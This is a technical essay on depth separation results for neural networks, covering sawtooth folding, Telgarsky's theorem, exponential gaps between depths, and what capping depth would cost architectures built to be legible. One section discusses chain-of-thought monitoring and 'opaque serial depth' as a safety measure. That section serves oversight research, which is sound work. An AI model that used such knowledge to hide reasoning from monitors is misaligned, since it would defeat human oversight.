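# What depth separation results imply for limiting neural network architectures to make them legible

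## Depth, width and the reasons for limiting them

A typical depth separation theorem shows that a neural network with several layers can compute some function with few units, while a network with fewer layers needs far more, often exponentially many in the number of inputs. Theorists study such functions to learn why depth helps. The theorems also bear on a proposal in AI safety that developers restrict the design of their networks so that people can work out what the networks compute. Limiting the number of layers may rule out some useful computations, and depth separation results seem like the natural place to find out which ones.

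### A network small enough to read

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function, the activation, to the total. The most important activation here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a feedforward network, the units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before it.

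Consider a network with one input x, two ReLU units and one output:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

At x = ¼ the first unit gives ¼ and the second gives 0, so the output is ½. At x = ½ the output is 1. At x = ¾ the units give ¾ and ¼, so the output is 1½ − 1 = ½, and at x = 1 the output is 0. Between 0 and 1 the graph is a tent, with its peak where the second unit switches on. Every ReLU network computes a function of this kind, made of straight pieces joined at creases. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, prove the converse, that ReLU networks can compute every continuous piecewise-linear function.

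The two units form a hidden layer, which sits between the input and the output. Depth is the number of layers of weights. The tent network has depth 2 because one set of weights leads into the hidden layer and another leads out of it. Its width, the number of units in its largest layer, is 2.

Papers count depth differently. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) and *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) include the final layer, which only adds up weighted outputs. Petersen and Zech count only hidden layers, which gives the tent network depth 1. Some of the best-known theorems concern the effect of a single extra layer, so a reader who mixes the two conventions will misread them. From here on, depth means the number of layers of weights, whatever convention the original paper uses.

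Suppose the tent network is used to approximate the parabola g(x) = 4x(1 − x), which also rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The gap between them is widest at x = ¼ and x = ¾, where the parabola is at ¾ and the tent is at ½, a difference of ¼. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared gap is 1/30, or about 0.03. This average, taken over a stated distribution of inputs, is the approximation error. It is a less strict measure than the widest gap. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, points out that a network can do well on average and still behave badly on rare inputs.

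The other quantity is the Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which a function's output changes with its input. It is 2 for the tent and 4 for the parabola, which is steepest at its two ends. A function with a large Lipschitz constant can rise and fall quickly, and a network generally needs more units to approximate it.

### What one hidden layer can do

With enough units, a network of depth 2, which has one hidden layer, can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes. Several mathematicians proved versions of this result, the universal approximation theorem, around 1989. *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* (2024) credits the most general version to Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken, who showed that a continuous activation has this property exactly when it is not a polynomial. If the activation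 is a polynomial of degree k, the network's output is also a polynomial of degree at most k, however many units it has. The ReLU is not a polynomial, so it has the property. Gühring, Raslan and Kutyniok stress in their review, *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), that the theorem gives no useful bound on the width. A claim that a continuous function "needs" depth can therefore only be about the size of the network required.

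Zhao works through a construction for one input that shows how large the width gets. Applied to the parabola with a maximum error of 0.1, the construction cuts the interval into 40 equal pieces and puts a unit at each cut that switches from 0 to 1 there. Each unit is weighted by the change in the target since the previous cut, so the output is a staircase that follows the target. Each step is 1/40 wide and the target changes by at most 4/40 across it, so the error never exceeds 0.1. This takes about 40 units. Eldan and Shamir include a bound of the same form in their theorem. On the line, a number of units proportional to the length of the interval times the Lipschitz constant, divided by the tolerance, is enough.

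With ten inputs, the same grid has 40 to the power 10 boxes, roughly 10,000 trillion. There are better constructions than a grid, but the network size in the general guarantees grows in a similar way. *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (2020) shows that for a continuous function with d inputs and tolerance ε, on the order of ε^(−d) hidden units are enough. This number grows exponentially with d, so a network of that size is impractical for an image with thousands of pixels.

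Whether depth helps depends on the function, so these results are not a general argument for deeper networks. Some functions of many inputs can be approximated well by a single hidden layer of modest size. Zhao gives the classic example, Andrew Barron's theorem that k hidden units bring the average squared error down to the order of 1/k for functions whose high-frequency components are small enough. Other classes of functions require very large networks at any depth. Gühring and colleagues report that a single ReLU architecture that can approximate every function with s bounded derivatives, to within ε at every point, needs a number of weights that grows at least like ε^(−d/2s), which is exponential in the number of inputs d however many layers the network has.

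An argument for depth has to identify a function that a deep network can compute at a modest size but that any shallower network must be very large to compute. Vardi and Shamir define a depth separation as a function of d inputs that a network of some depth can approximate with a size polynomial in d, while no network of smaller depth can do so at polynomial size. Polynomial size is a crude threshold, but exponential separations exist, and the difference in size can be very large. For d = 100, d² is 10,000 and 2^d is about 10^30.

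### Legibility and four ways to limit an architecture

The tent network contains six numbers, and anyone who can do arithmetic can say what it computes and why. Nobody can do this for a large network. Petersen and Zech attribute this to the repeated interplay of linear maps and non-linear activations, which often leaves a network a black box even to people who know all its weights. Legibility is how far a person, or a tool that a person can check, can work out what a network computes and why. There is no agreed scale for it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes one test, based on the idea that someone who understands a thing can answer questions about it. A point in a computation is interpretable if people can use the information there to answer questions about the model's reasoning.

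A network's architecture is the design that engineers choose before training. It specifies the number of layers, their width, which units connect to which, and the activation function they use. A legibility limit is a restriction on the architecture meant to make the network more legible. Four kinds of limit matter here.

The crudest limit meant to make a network legible is a cap on the number of layers. Each layer works on the results of the one before, so fewer layers leave a shorter chain of intermediate quantities to explain. An additive structure requires the output to be a sum of separate functions, each of one input or a few, so that a person can plot each function and read off its contribution. Sparse weights fix most of the weights at zero, and a feature bottleneck forces the whole computation through a layer of quantities that people can name. The hope in both cases is that each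 part depends on few enough things, or on familiar enough things, for someone to trace it. Engineers also use sparse weights to have fewer parameters to train. A cap on the amount of computation between readable steps is meant to make a model do any long piece of reasoning where people can read it.

### Transformers and chain of thought

Understanding that last limit requires knowing how language models work. Nearly all of them are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an operation called attention first adds information from earlier tokens' vectors to each token's vector. A small feedforward network then processes each vector separately. After the last block, the model computes probabilities for the next token, picks a token,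 adds it to the text and starts again from the first block.

For a transformer, depth means the number of blocks and width means the length of the vector, though some studies use width to mean the number of attention heads, the attention operations that run in parallel within a block. Depth in blocks is not comparable with depth in layers of weights, because one block contains several such layers. The word "layer" is also imprecise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether a normalisation step, which only rescales a vector, should count as one. In their formulas, they count attention and the feedforward part as separate layers, so a model of 60 blocks has 120 layers.

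Chain of thought, the text that a language model writes as intermediate reasoning before its answer, lets a transformer perform more sequential computation than its depth allows for a single token. Information in a transformer can move to later blocks and later tokens, but it can return to an earlier block only through a token that the model has written. A model of 60 blocks that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can therefore perform up to 60,000 block computations in sequence, but never more than 60 without writing a token.

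Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind base a safety argument on this fact. If a task takes a long enough sequence of steps, a transformer has to put some of its reasoning into the chain of thought, where people or other programs can look for signs of trouble. They call the longest stretch of computation without a readable step "opaque serial depth". *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, by Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety group Redwood Research, notes that this depth is proportional to the number of layers in a standard transformer. The researchers urge developers to measure and publish it, because some new designs could greatly increase it. The old theoretical question of what a network can do with few layers has therefore become a dispute about which language models companies should build.

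### The inference and its assumptions

The worry about all such limits is that some functions need depth and legible architectures restrict it, so legible architectures lose capabilities. Depth separation theorems show that some functions need depth in the sense that a shallower network would have to be much larger to approximate them. Concluding that legible architectures lose capabilities, and then judging whether a limit is worth having, takes four assumptions that the theorems do not supply.

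1. The functions matter. To prove a separation, a mathematician needs only one hard function and is free to pick whichever makes the proof go through. Vardi and Shamir observed in 2020 that, as far as they knew, every separation for continuous inputs used a function that depends either on a single input or on nothing but the distance from the origin. It is far from obvious that recognising a tumour or writing a program involves anything of the sort.

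2. Training can find them. A theorem about what a network can represent concerns the best possible choice of weights. Training is a particular procedure that starts from random weights and adjusts them little by little to reduce the error on examples, and it may never arrive at that choice. Zhao treats the two as separate problems for this reason. If training a deep network would not have found the function anyway, a ban on deep networks forfeits nothing.

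3. The limit really restricts depth. A cap on layers does so by definition. But a network with sparse weights can have as many layers as any other, and whatever it loses, it loses for some other reason. A cap on unread computation restricts depth only between one readable step and the next, and a language model under such a cap can still carry out a long computation by writing more.

4. The limit really improves legibility. The conclusion about lost capabilities would stand without this one. The bargain would not, since people accept the loss only for the sake of understanding the network better. And there is some reason for doubt: if a shallow network has to be enormously wide to do the work of a deep one, a person who wants to understand it has a short chain of steps to follow and perhaps billions of units at each of them.

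## Repeated composition and the sawtooth function

Repeatedly feeding the tent network's output back in as its input turns a very simple function into a very jagged one. Matus Telgarsky based the best-known depth separation on this in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016). The construction is the easiest place to see what a layer contributes, because it needs only one input, and one can count the straight pieces of a one-input function exactly.

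### Folding the line

The tent function is Δ(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) for x between 0 and 1. As x goes from 0 to ½, Δ(x) rises from 0 to 1, so Δ(Δ(x)) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. As x goes from ½ to 1, Δ(x) falls from 1 to 0, and Δ(Δ(x)) rises and falls again. For example, Δ(Δ(¼)) = Δ(½) = 1 and Δ(Δ(½)) = Δ(1) = 0. The graph of Δ(Δ(x)) therefore has two peaks and four straight pieces, each half as wide and twice as steep as the pieces of Δ.

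Every further application splits each piece into two. After k applications the graph is a sawtooth with 2^k pieces and 2^(k−1) identical peaks, so ten applications give 1,024 pieces and 512 peaks. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) describes each application as a fold: the part of the graph above height ½ folds down over the part below, and stretching the result by a factor of two restores the full height. Folding a strip of paper in half ten times likewise makes 1,024 layers, because each fold doubles the number of layers.

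Each fold takes two units. Every hidden layer after the first computes ReLU(2u − 4v) and ReLU(2u − 4v − ½), where u and v are the outputs of the previous layer's units. A sawtooth with 2^k pieces therefore takes k hidden layers of two units each. Telgarsky's theorems use two layers and three units per tent because they put an extra ReLU around 2u − 4v. The extra ReLU is convenient for the proof and doesn't change the function.

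### Counting pieces

A single hidden layer needs at least 1,023 ReLU units to compute the same sawtooth, which has 1,024 pieces and therefore 1,023 creases. A ReLU unit with one input is flat on one side of some point and sloped on the other, so its graph has one crease. A weighted sum of w such units has at most w creases, which divide the line into at most w + 1 pieces. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2016) proves that p units are always enough for a function with p pieces. The sawtooth can therefore be built with 1,024 units, with one setting the initial slope and each of the others making one crease.

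A second hidden layer can multiply the number of pieces. Suppose the two layers have w₁ and w₂ units. Within each of the w₁ + 1 pieces that the first layer creates, every first-layer output is a straight line, so the input to each second-layer unit is also a straight line and crosses zero at most once. Each second-layer unit therefore adds at most one crease inside the piece, and together they cut it into at most w₂ + 1 parts. This gives at most (w₁ + 1)(w₂ + 1) pieces overall. Each later layer multiplies this bound by its own width plus one.

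Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, show that for any choice of layer widths of at least three units, some network attains this product exactly. Adding a unit to a layer slightly increases one factor, while adding a layer adds a new factor.

This advantage depends on having few inputs. With several inputs, the pieces become regions of the input space. Serra and colleagues prove that when there are at least as many inputs as units, a single hidden layer can produce more regions than the same units split into several layers of equal size. Counting pieces is therefore not a general argument for depth, and it is weakest for small networks with large images as input.

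### Trading width for depth

A wider layer can do several folds at once. The four units in

4·ReLU(x) − 8·ReLU(x − ¼) + 8·ReLU(x − ½) − 8·ReLU(x − ¾)

produce the same four pieces as two tents in a row. Five layers of this kind give 4^5 = 1,024 pieces. A layer of 32 units does five folds, and two such layers give 32² = 1,024. The table compares these networks with the smallest total that the piece count allows.

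| Hidden layers | Units in each | Total units | Minimum by piece count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 | 62 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,023 |

A network with L hidden layers can do k folds by doing k/L in each layer, for which a width of 2^(k/L) is enough (rounding k/L up if L does not divide k). This width is nearly the smallest possible. L layers of width w make at most (w + 1)^L pieces, and k folds make 2^k pieces, so the width must be at least 2^(k/L) − 1, one unit less than the construction uses.

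Under this rule, halving the number of hidden layers squares the width. The total number of units stays the same when the width is 2, since two layers of two units become one layer of four, but it grows 16-fold when the width is 32. A sawtooth with 100 folds needs 200 units in 100 hidden layers, 200 in 50 layers and 400 in 25. In 10 layers it needs 10,240, in 5 layers about 5 million, and in a single layer about 10^30, which is too many to build.

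When a designer caps depth to make a network legible, how severe the cap is matters far more than whether there is one. Removing half the layers of the 100-fold network would not increase the number of units it needs, and keeping only a quarter of the layers would just double it. The number becomes prohibitively large at very small depths, which include the shallow models that people can most easily draw on a page.

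A recent result has the same form for inputs made of bits. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, exhibit a function of n bits that a ReLU network of constant width computes at depth n + 1, while a network of depth d and width w can compute it only if w^d is at least of the order of 2^n. The result holds only for exact computation, though. If one cuts off the output after a number of digits that still leaves an exponentially small error, a threshold circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute it. (A threshold circuit is a network on bits whose gates output 1 when a weighted sum passes a threshold.)

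### Telgarsky's theorem

Telgarsky's theorem shows that a shallow network with far fewer pieces than the sawtooth's 1,024 cannot even approximate the sawtooth closely, let alone reproduce it exactly.

In the 2016 version, for every whole number k ≥ 1 there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units whose output differs from that of any ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units by at least 1/64 on average. This is the absolute difference, averaged evenly over the inputs. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, gives a tighter version for L ≥ 2, in which the deep network has 2L² + 4 layers and 3L² + 6 units, the shallow ones have at most L layers and 2^L units, and the average difference is at least 1/32. Both deep networks compute a repeated tent, with k³ + 4 folds in the paper and L² + 2 in the notes. The paper needs more folds because its argument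 also covers shallow networks with other kinds of unit, such as units that output the largest of several polynomials. From here on, "Telgarsky's theorem" refers to the 2021 version.

For L = 20, the deep network has 804 layers and 1,206 units, and no network of 20 layers with up to about a million units approximates it closely. The theorem is weak for small L. At L = 7, it excludes only shallow networks of up to 128 units, fewer than the 153 in the deep network. In such cases, the width rule gives a more realistic estimate of the size a shallow network needs, at least to copy the deep network exactly.

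The proof compares the number of pieces. A network with at most L layers and 2^L units has at most 2^(L²) pieces, while the target has 2^(L²+2), four times as many. Arora and colleagues give a simple way to finish the argument:

1. The target's pieces pair up into triangles, so there are twice as many triangles as the shallow network has pieces. At least half of the triangles therefore have no crease of the shallow network inside them.
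2. Over each of those triangles the shallow network's output is a straight line. The best straight line is flat at height ½, and its average gap from the triangle is ¼.
3. Half of the inputs, at an average gap of at least ¼, give an overall gap of at least ⅛.

This is a better constant than Telgarsky's 1/32. It also means the shallow network does poorly, because a function that always outputs ½ has an average gap of ¼.

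This proof works only if the triangles are evenly spaced. Repeating the parabola 4x(1 − x) produces just as many peaks as repeating the tent, but they crowd towards the two ends of the interval, where a shallow network can get them wrong without adding much to its average error. Telgarsky notes that for the parabola the constant in this proof would have to shrink as L grows.

The 2015 paper puts the same idea in terms of classification. The sawtooth network, with 20 units in ten hidden layers, correctly classifies 1,024 evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. Telgarsky shows that a function with t pieces mislabels at least a fraction (n − 4t)/(3n) of n such points. A network with a single hidden layer of 127 units has at most 128 pieces, so it mislabels at least a sixth of the points, whatever its weights.

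Telgarsky's theorem compares depths that are far apart, L and roughly L². With one input, adding a second hidden layer cannot exponentially reduce the number of units needed, because two hidden layers of w units make at most (w + 1)² linear pieces, and one hidden layer of (w + 1)² units can always replace them. With many inputs, *Every Layer Counts* (2026) proves an exponential gap between every pair of neighbouring depths from 2 upwards. Telgarsky's extension to several inputs does not show this, because its target function depends only on the first input.

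### The price of the construction

Each piece of the sawtooth rises or falls by 1 over a width of 1/2^k, so its slope has magnitude 2^k. The Lipschitz constant doubles with every fold, and so does the effect of a small error in the input. With ten folds, rounding the input to three decimal places can change the output by a half. With thirty folds, an error of one part in a billion can change the output from 0 to 1.

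No choice of weights avoids this, because the folding depends on the stretching. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) consider a tent function whose peak height is at most ½. Its output never passes the midpoint of the next tent, so it never reaches the half that slopes down. Repeated composition therefore gives only a vertically rescaled copy of the original tent, with a single peak.

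They also measure a network's size by its weights instead of its number of units. For ReLU networks, this measure is essentially the sum, over all routes from input to output, of the product of the weights along each route. By this measure, a network that computes a sawtooth with k folds has size at least (2^k − 1)·2^k at any depth, which is over a million for k = 10. For functions of one input, extra layers can never reduce this size below half of what a single hidden layer requires. Depth therefore reduces the number of units needed for the sawtooth but reduces the size of the weights by almost nothing. This is one reason to be careful about drawing practical lessons from the theorem. Telgarsky gives another, which is that ordinary training is unlikely to find such networks.

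Smoother functions also benefit from folding, though less. The parabola x² equals x minus a sum of sawtooths, in which the sawtooth with j folds has weight 1/4^j. The weights shrink faster than the slopes grow, so the sum never becomes steep. Telgarsky, who credits the idea to Dmitry Yarotsky and others, shows in his notes that ten terms bring the largest error below one part in four million with 40 units in 20 layers. A single hidden layer would need more than 700 units for that accuracy, because the best straight line over an interval of width h misses x² by up to h²/8. For an error of 0.01, however, four straight pieces are enough, and a single hidden layer of four units can make them. For a function this smooth, a cap on depth is a disadvantage only when the user needs many digits of precision.

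## What one extra layer saves in many dimensions

A second hidden layer can save exponentially many units when a network has many inputs, but not when it has only one. Eldan and Shamir first proved this by comparing depth 3 with depth 2 on a target function that depends only on the input's distance from the origin. Later work proved similar results under weaker conditions, and a 2026 theorem covers every pair of consecutive depths.

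### Computing a distance

The norm ‖x‖ of an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) is its distance from the origin, so ‖x‖² = x₁² + … + x_d². A function is radial if its value depends only on the norm of its input.

A depth-3 network can approximate a radial function in two stages. In the first hidden layer, a separate group of units for each input xᵢ approximates xᵢ². The weights into the second hidden layer sum these to give the squared norm, and the second hidden layer approximates a function of that number. Both stages approximate only functions of a single variable, so the number of units does not grow exponentially with the number of inputs, d. Eldan and Shamir's network has a width proportional to d^(19/4), which is about 1.5 million for 20 inputs if the constant is 1.

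A depth-2 network cannot compute the squared norm as an intermediate step. Its output is a sum of units, and each unit depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, so the unit's output is constant in every direction perpendicular to its weight vector. The graph of a ReLU unit has one straight, endless fold, and a round shape requires folds in many directions. A modest number of directions is enough in the plane, but the number of clearly different directions grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

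Eldan and Shamir formalized and proved this intuition. For every large enough dimension d, there are an input distribution and a nearly radial target that every depth-2 network of width up to c·e^(cd) approximates with error at least c, where c is a positive constant that does not depend on d. This holds for weights of any size and almost any activation function.

### Why one hidden layer fails

The proof uses Fourier analysis, which represents a function as a sum of waves. Each wave has a direction and a frequency, so one can plot it as a point in d-dimensional space that lies in the wave's direction from the origin, at a distance equal to its frequency. The function's spectrum is the amount of each wave it contains. The total squared difference between two functions equals the total squared difference between their spectra, so a network that approximates the target well must also approximate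 the target's spectrum well.

1. A unit varies in one direction only, so all its waves point that way and its spectrum lies on a line through the origin. The spectrum of a depth-2 network with w units lies on w such lines.
2. The approximation error gives more weight to likelier inputs. To account for this, one multiplies both the network and the target by the square root of the probability density before comparing them. Eldan and Shamir choose a density whose square root has a solid ball as its spectrum. Multiplying by it smears every point of the network's spectrum into a ball of some radius R, so the lines thicken into tubes of radius R.
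3. On a sphere of radius 2R, a tube covers the points within 30 degrees of its axis. This is 13% of the sphere in three dimensions, but only about one part in 2.5 million in 20 dimensions. The share keeps falling exponentially with d, and it is smaller still on larger spheres.
4. Multiplying a radial target by a radial density leaves it radial, so its spectrum spreads evenly over every sphere. If a fixed share of that spectrum lies beyond radius 2R, a network with few units can match almost none of that share, and the rest counts as error. Matching it takes exponentially many tubes, and therefore exponentially many units.

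Most of the remaining technical work goes into finding a radial target with enough of its spectrum that far out. Eldan and Shamir divide a range of distances from the origin into thin shells, whose number grows like d². They set the target to +1 on some shells, −1 on others, and 0 where the density is too low. The sharp jumps produce high frequencies, and at least half of each shell's spectrum, measured by its squared size, lies beyond 2R. The shells' contributions could cancel when added together, but if the signs are picked at random, the cross terms average out to zero. Some choice of signs must therefore preserve enough of the high frequencies, though the proof doesn't identify it. A depth-3 network then replaces the jumps with steep slopes, with a small loss of accuracy.

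The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the activation, which could even differ between units, so the lower bound applies to any sum of reasonably well-behaved functions that each take a single weighted sum of the inputs. *Depth separation beyond radial functions* (Venturi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument from radial targets to waves that change direction wherever an input changes sign, with inputs that are independent of each other. Like Eldan and Shamir's proof, this one needs a heavy-tailed distribution, in which inputs far from the origin are fairly common.

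### Bounded inputs and gentler targets

*Depth Separation for Neural Networks* (Daniely, 2017) gave a much shorter proof with inputs from a bounded region. The input is a pair of points x and x′, each uniformly distributed on the unit sphere. The target is sin(πd³⟨x, x′⟩), where ⟨x, x′⟩ is the inner product, or the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Since both points have length 1, the inner product equals ½‖x + x′‖² − 1, so a depth-3 network can compute it in the same way as a squared norm. A depth-2 network with weights up to 2^d needs a width of at least 2^(c·d log d), for some constant c > 0, to bring the error below about 0.0003.

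The target is very steep. It goes through d³ full waves as the inner product runs from −1 to 1, which is 8,000 for d = 20. The depth-3 network is large, although its size is polynomial in d. Daniely's bound on its width is 16πd⁵/ε for a maximum error of ε, or about 1.6 billion units for d = 20 and ε = 0.1.

When a target function is steep, it is hard to tell what the extra layer is for. Shrinking the target's output or stretching its domain always makes it flatter, but shrinking the output also shrinks the error. Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, put the earlier results on a common scale, with inputs mostly in a ball of radius 1 and a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with d. On that scale, the error that Eldan and Shamir's theorem guarantees shrinks like 1/d⁵, and Daniely's shrinks like 1/d³. For d = 100, the guaranteed errors are one part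 in ten billion and one part in a million, apart from constants, so a depth-2 network of moderate size might still be accurate enough for any practical purpose.

Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019) showed that radial targets have no exponential gap when the radius, the steepness and the error are all constants, because polynomial width is then enough at depth 2. Safran, Reichman and Valiant found a non-radial target that does have the gap. It takes two strings of d bits, counts the positions where both have a 1, and outputs 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. A depth-3 ReLU network of width 2d computes this exactly. Its first hidden layer uses two units per position to check whether both bits are 1, and its second applies a zigzag function that maps even counts to 0 and odd counts to 1.

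Fitting this target into the unit ball requires shrinking the bit strings, which brings strings with different answers close together and makes the target steep. Adding 2d inputs that the target ignores, for 4d in all, fixes this by keeping every pair of strings at least 0.4 away from every other pair. Replacing each point with a small cube then makes the inputs vary continuously.

On this distribution, a depth-2 network has an error above 1/400 unless its width or its weights are exponential in d. The 1/400 was chosen for convenience, and the same proof works for any error below 1/16. For comparison, always answering ½ gives an error of ¼.

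The proof turns a network that is right on average into one that is right on every pair of strings. Safran and colleagues randomly scramble the strings in ways that preserve the answer, run many copies of the network side by side in a single hidden layer, and average their outputs. A classical theorem about threshold circuits shows that the resulting network must be exponentially wide.

Exponential gaps also appear for standard Gaussian inputs, where each coordinate independently follows a bell curve. Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026) prove this in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure* for the target sin(4π√d‖x‖²), and they checked the proof by computer in the proof language Lean. The target is radial, meaning it depends only on the length of x, so it can overlap only with what remains of a unit after averaging over all rotations. For the rapidly oscillating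 part of the target, this overlap is at most 2^(−d/4) times the size of the unit's output, so the shallower network needs on the order of 2^(d/4) units.

This calculation also shows why the theorem limits the weights, because a unit with an exponentially large output could make up for its tiny overlap. With weights of order d and a fixed error, a depth-2 network needs a width of at least about 2^(d/4)/d², while the depth-3 network has a width of about d^(7/2). If all the constants are 1, the depth-2 bound exceeds the depth-3 width only above about 160 inputs.

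### A gap between every pair of neighbouring depths

All these results rule out a single hidden layer. For ten years after Eldan and Shamir's paper, nobody could prove an exponential gap between two fixed depths when the shallower network had depth 3 or more. Krishnan and Mossel's trade-off does not give one either, because their bound requires only constant width when the shallow network has just one layer fewer than the deep one.

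In *Every Layer Counts*, published in August 2026, Itay Safran proves such a gap for all neighbouring depths. For every k ≥ 2 and every number of inputs d ≥ 2, there are a target and a distribution of inputs such that:

- a network of depth k + 1 computes the target exactly with a width of at most C·d⁴, where C is a fixed constant;
- every network of depth k with a width of at most 2^d/(2d(k − 1)) has an approximation error of at least 1/24, whatever its weights.

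The target takes values between 0 and 1, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. A constant output of ½ gives an error of 1/12, and by the theorem, a shallow network of this width cannot reduce that error by more than half.

The construction resembles the folding of the sawtooth. It starts from a tent in one coordinate, 1 − |x₁|, on a cube of side 2 centred on the origin. A network of depth 1 has no hidden layer, so it can only compute a linear function plus a constant. Its best approximation to the tent is the constant ½, with an error of 1/12.

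Safran then adds a hidden layer at the front that makes 2^d copies of the target, compared with the two copies of a graph that a fold makes. The layer maps 2^d tiny cubes, one near each corner of a larger cube, onto the same cube, so the later layers' output appears in each tiny cube. Each time this step is repeated, it adds one layer and puts 2^d copies of the previous pattern into the new one. After k − 1 repetitions, the target has depth k + 1.

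If the copies sat exactly at the corners of a cube, a single hyperplane (the equivalent of a plane in d dimensions) could pass through half of them, and one unit could then be useful in 2^(d−1) copies at once. Safran prevents this by shifting each corner slightly, so that no hyperplane contains more than d of the shifted corners, and by making the copies small enough that no hyperplane touches more than d of them. Most of the d⁴ units compute the shifts.

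The lower bound follows from removing the shallow network's layers one at a time, starting at the input.

1. Each ReLU unit in the first hidden layer has its crease along one hyperplane. With w units, the creases touch at most wd of the 2^d copies.
2. Inside a copy that no crease touches, every first-layer unit is either on throughout or off throughout. The whole layer is therefore linear there, and one can merge it into the next layer without changing the output.
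3. On that copy, the network now has one layer fewer, and its target is the previous target in the construction. The same argument applies again.
4. After k − 1 removals the network has depth 1 and faces a plain tent, where its error is at least 1/12.

Each removal leaves at least a fraction 1 − wd/2^d of the copies, so the total error is at least (1/12)(1 − wd/2^d)^(k−1). For k = 3 and the largest width the theorem covers, 2^d/(4d), the first layer's creases touch at most a quarter of the large copies. Within each untouched large copy, the second layer's creases touch at most a quarter of the smaller copies. At least 9/16 of the tents therefore remain untouched, and the error is at least 9/16 of 1/12, or about 0.047, slightly more than 1/24.

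The theorem shows a saving only when the number of inputs, d, is large enough. If C is 1, then for d = 20 the deep network has a width of 160,000, while the theorem excludes depth-2 networks only up to a width of 26,214 and depth-3 networks up to 13,107, so it shows no saving. For d = 50, the deep width is 6.25 million, and the theorem excludes depth-2 networks up to a width of about 11 trillion and depth-3 networks up to about 5.6 trillion. The theorem first shows a saving for depth 3 over depth 2 at 24 inputs, and for depth 12 over depth 11 at 29, so the starting depth makes little difference. However, C is probably not 1. The counting in Safran's proof allows a value of about 11, which raises the threshold for depth 3 over depth 2 from 24 inputs to 29.

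Halving the depth of a very deep sawtooth network does not require more neurons. But the hierarchy shows that for any fixed cap on depth, some function that a slightly deeper network can handle requires an exponentially larger network within the cap. Safran built these functions to show this, though, and the copies in them are so small that stretching the target to a slope of at most 1 puts all the inputs at exponential distances from the origin.

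### Exact computation at depths 4 and 3

For exact computation, Safran also gives a target on an ordinary domain, the hypercube of points whose coordinates all lie between −1 and 1. Its values lie between 0 and 1, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 2√d, which is about 9 for 20 inputs. A depth-4 network computes it with hidden layers of at most C·d⁴, 2d and 1 units. Any depth-3 network that matches it everywhere on the hypercube needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units in its first hidden layer, or about 26,000 for d = 20, again with no limit on the weights.

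The target is a slightly distorted version of the pyramid 1 − (|x₁| + … + |x_d|), cut off at zero. At certain points on the pyramid's edge, a ridge runs down to the flat ground and stops. A depth-2 network cannot reproduce this, because the crease of a ReLU unit runs along an entire hyperplane. If a depth-3 network matches the pyramid near such a point, one of its first-layer creases must pass through the point. Otherwise the first layer would be linear nearby and could be merged into the second, and a depth-2 network would then match the pyramid there, which is impossible. Safran picks 2^(d−1) of these points and uses the distortion to shift them so that no hyperplane contains more than d, so the first layer needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units.

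This argument excludes only perfect agreement. A much narrower depth-3 network might still come very close to the target everywhere.

The result is about width. If width is unlimited, depth 3 may be enough for any piecewise-linear function. The standard test case is the maximum of several numbers. In August 2026, mathematicians knew how to compute it exactly at depth 3 for up to ten numbers. In October, *Two hidden layer suffice* (2026) gave a depth-3 construction for any number of inputs. The known lower bound on the width of the first hidden layer is about N²/2 units for N numbers, and the construction matches it asymptotically. It is still unknown how wide the second hidden layer has to be.

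### The results compared

The table leaves out constant factors, and c is a positive constant that differs from row to row. The last column gives the weights the lower bound allows the shallow network. For Safran and colleagues, the number of inputs is 4d.

| Result | Target | Depths | Deep width | Shallow width needed | Inputs | Shallow weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Shamir | +1 or −1 on thin shells | 3 and 2 | d^(19/4) | e^(cd) | Radial, heavy-tailed | Any |
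| Daniely | sin(πd³⟨x, x′⟩) | 3 and 2 | d⁵/ε | 2^(c·d log d) | Uniform on two unit spheres | Up to 2^d |
| Venturi and colleagues | Waves that change direction | 3 and 2 | Polynomial in d and 1/ε | Exponential in d | Independent, heavy-tailed | Any |
| Safran and colleagues | Parity of the matching 1s in two bit strings | 3 and 2 | 2d | e^(cd) | Small cubes in the unit ball | Less than exponential |
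| Bortolotto and colleagues | sin(4π√d‖x‖²) | 3 and 2 | d^(7/2)/ε | 2^(d/4)/d² | Standard Gaussian | Up to order d |
| *Every Layer Counts*, approximation | Nested copies of a tent | k + 1 and k | d⁴ | 2^d/(2d(k − 1)) | Cubes at exponential distance | Any |
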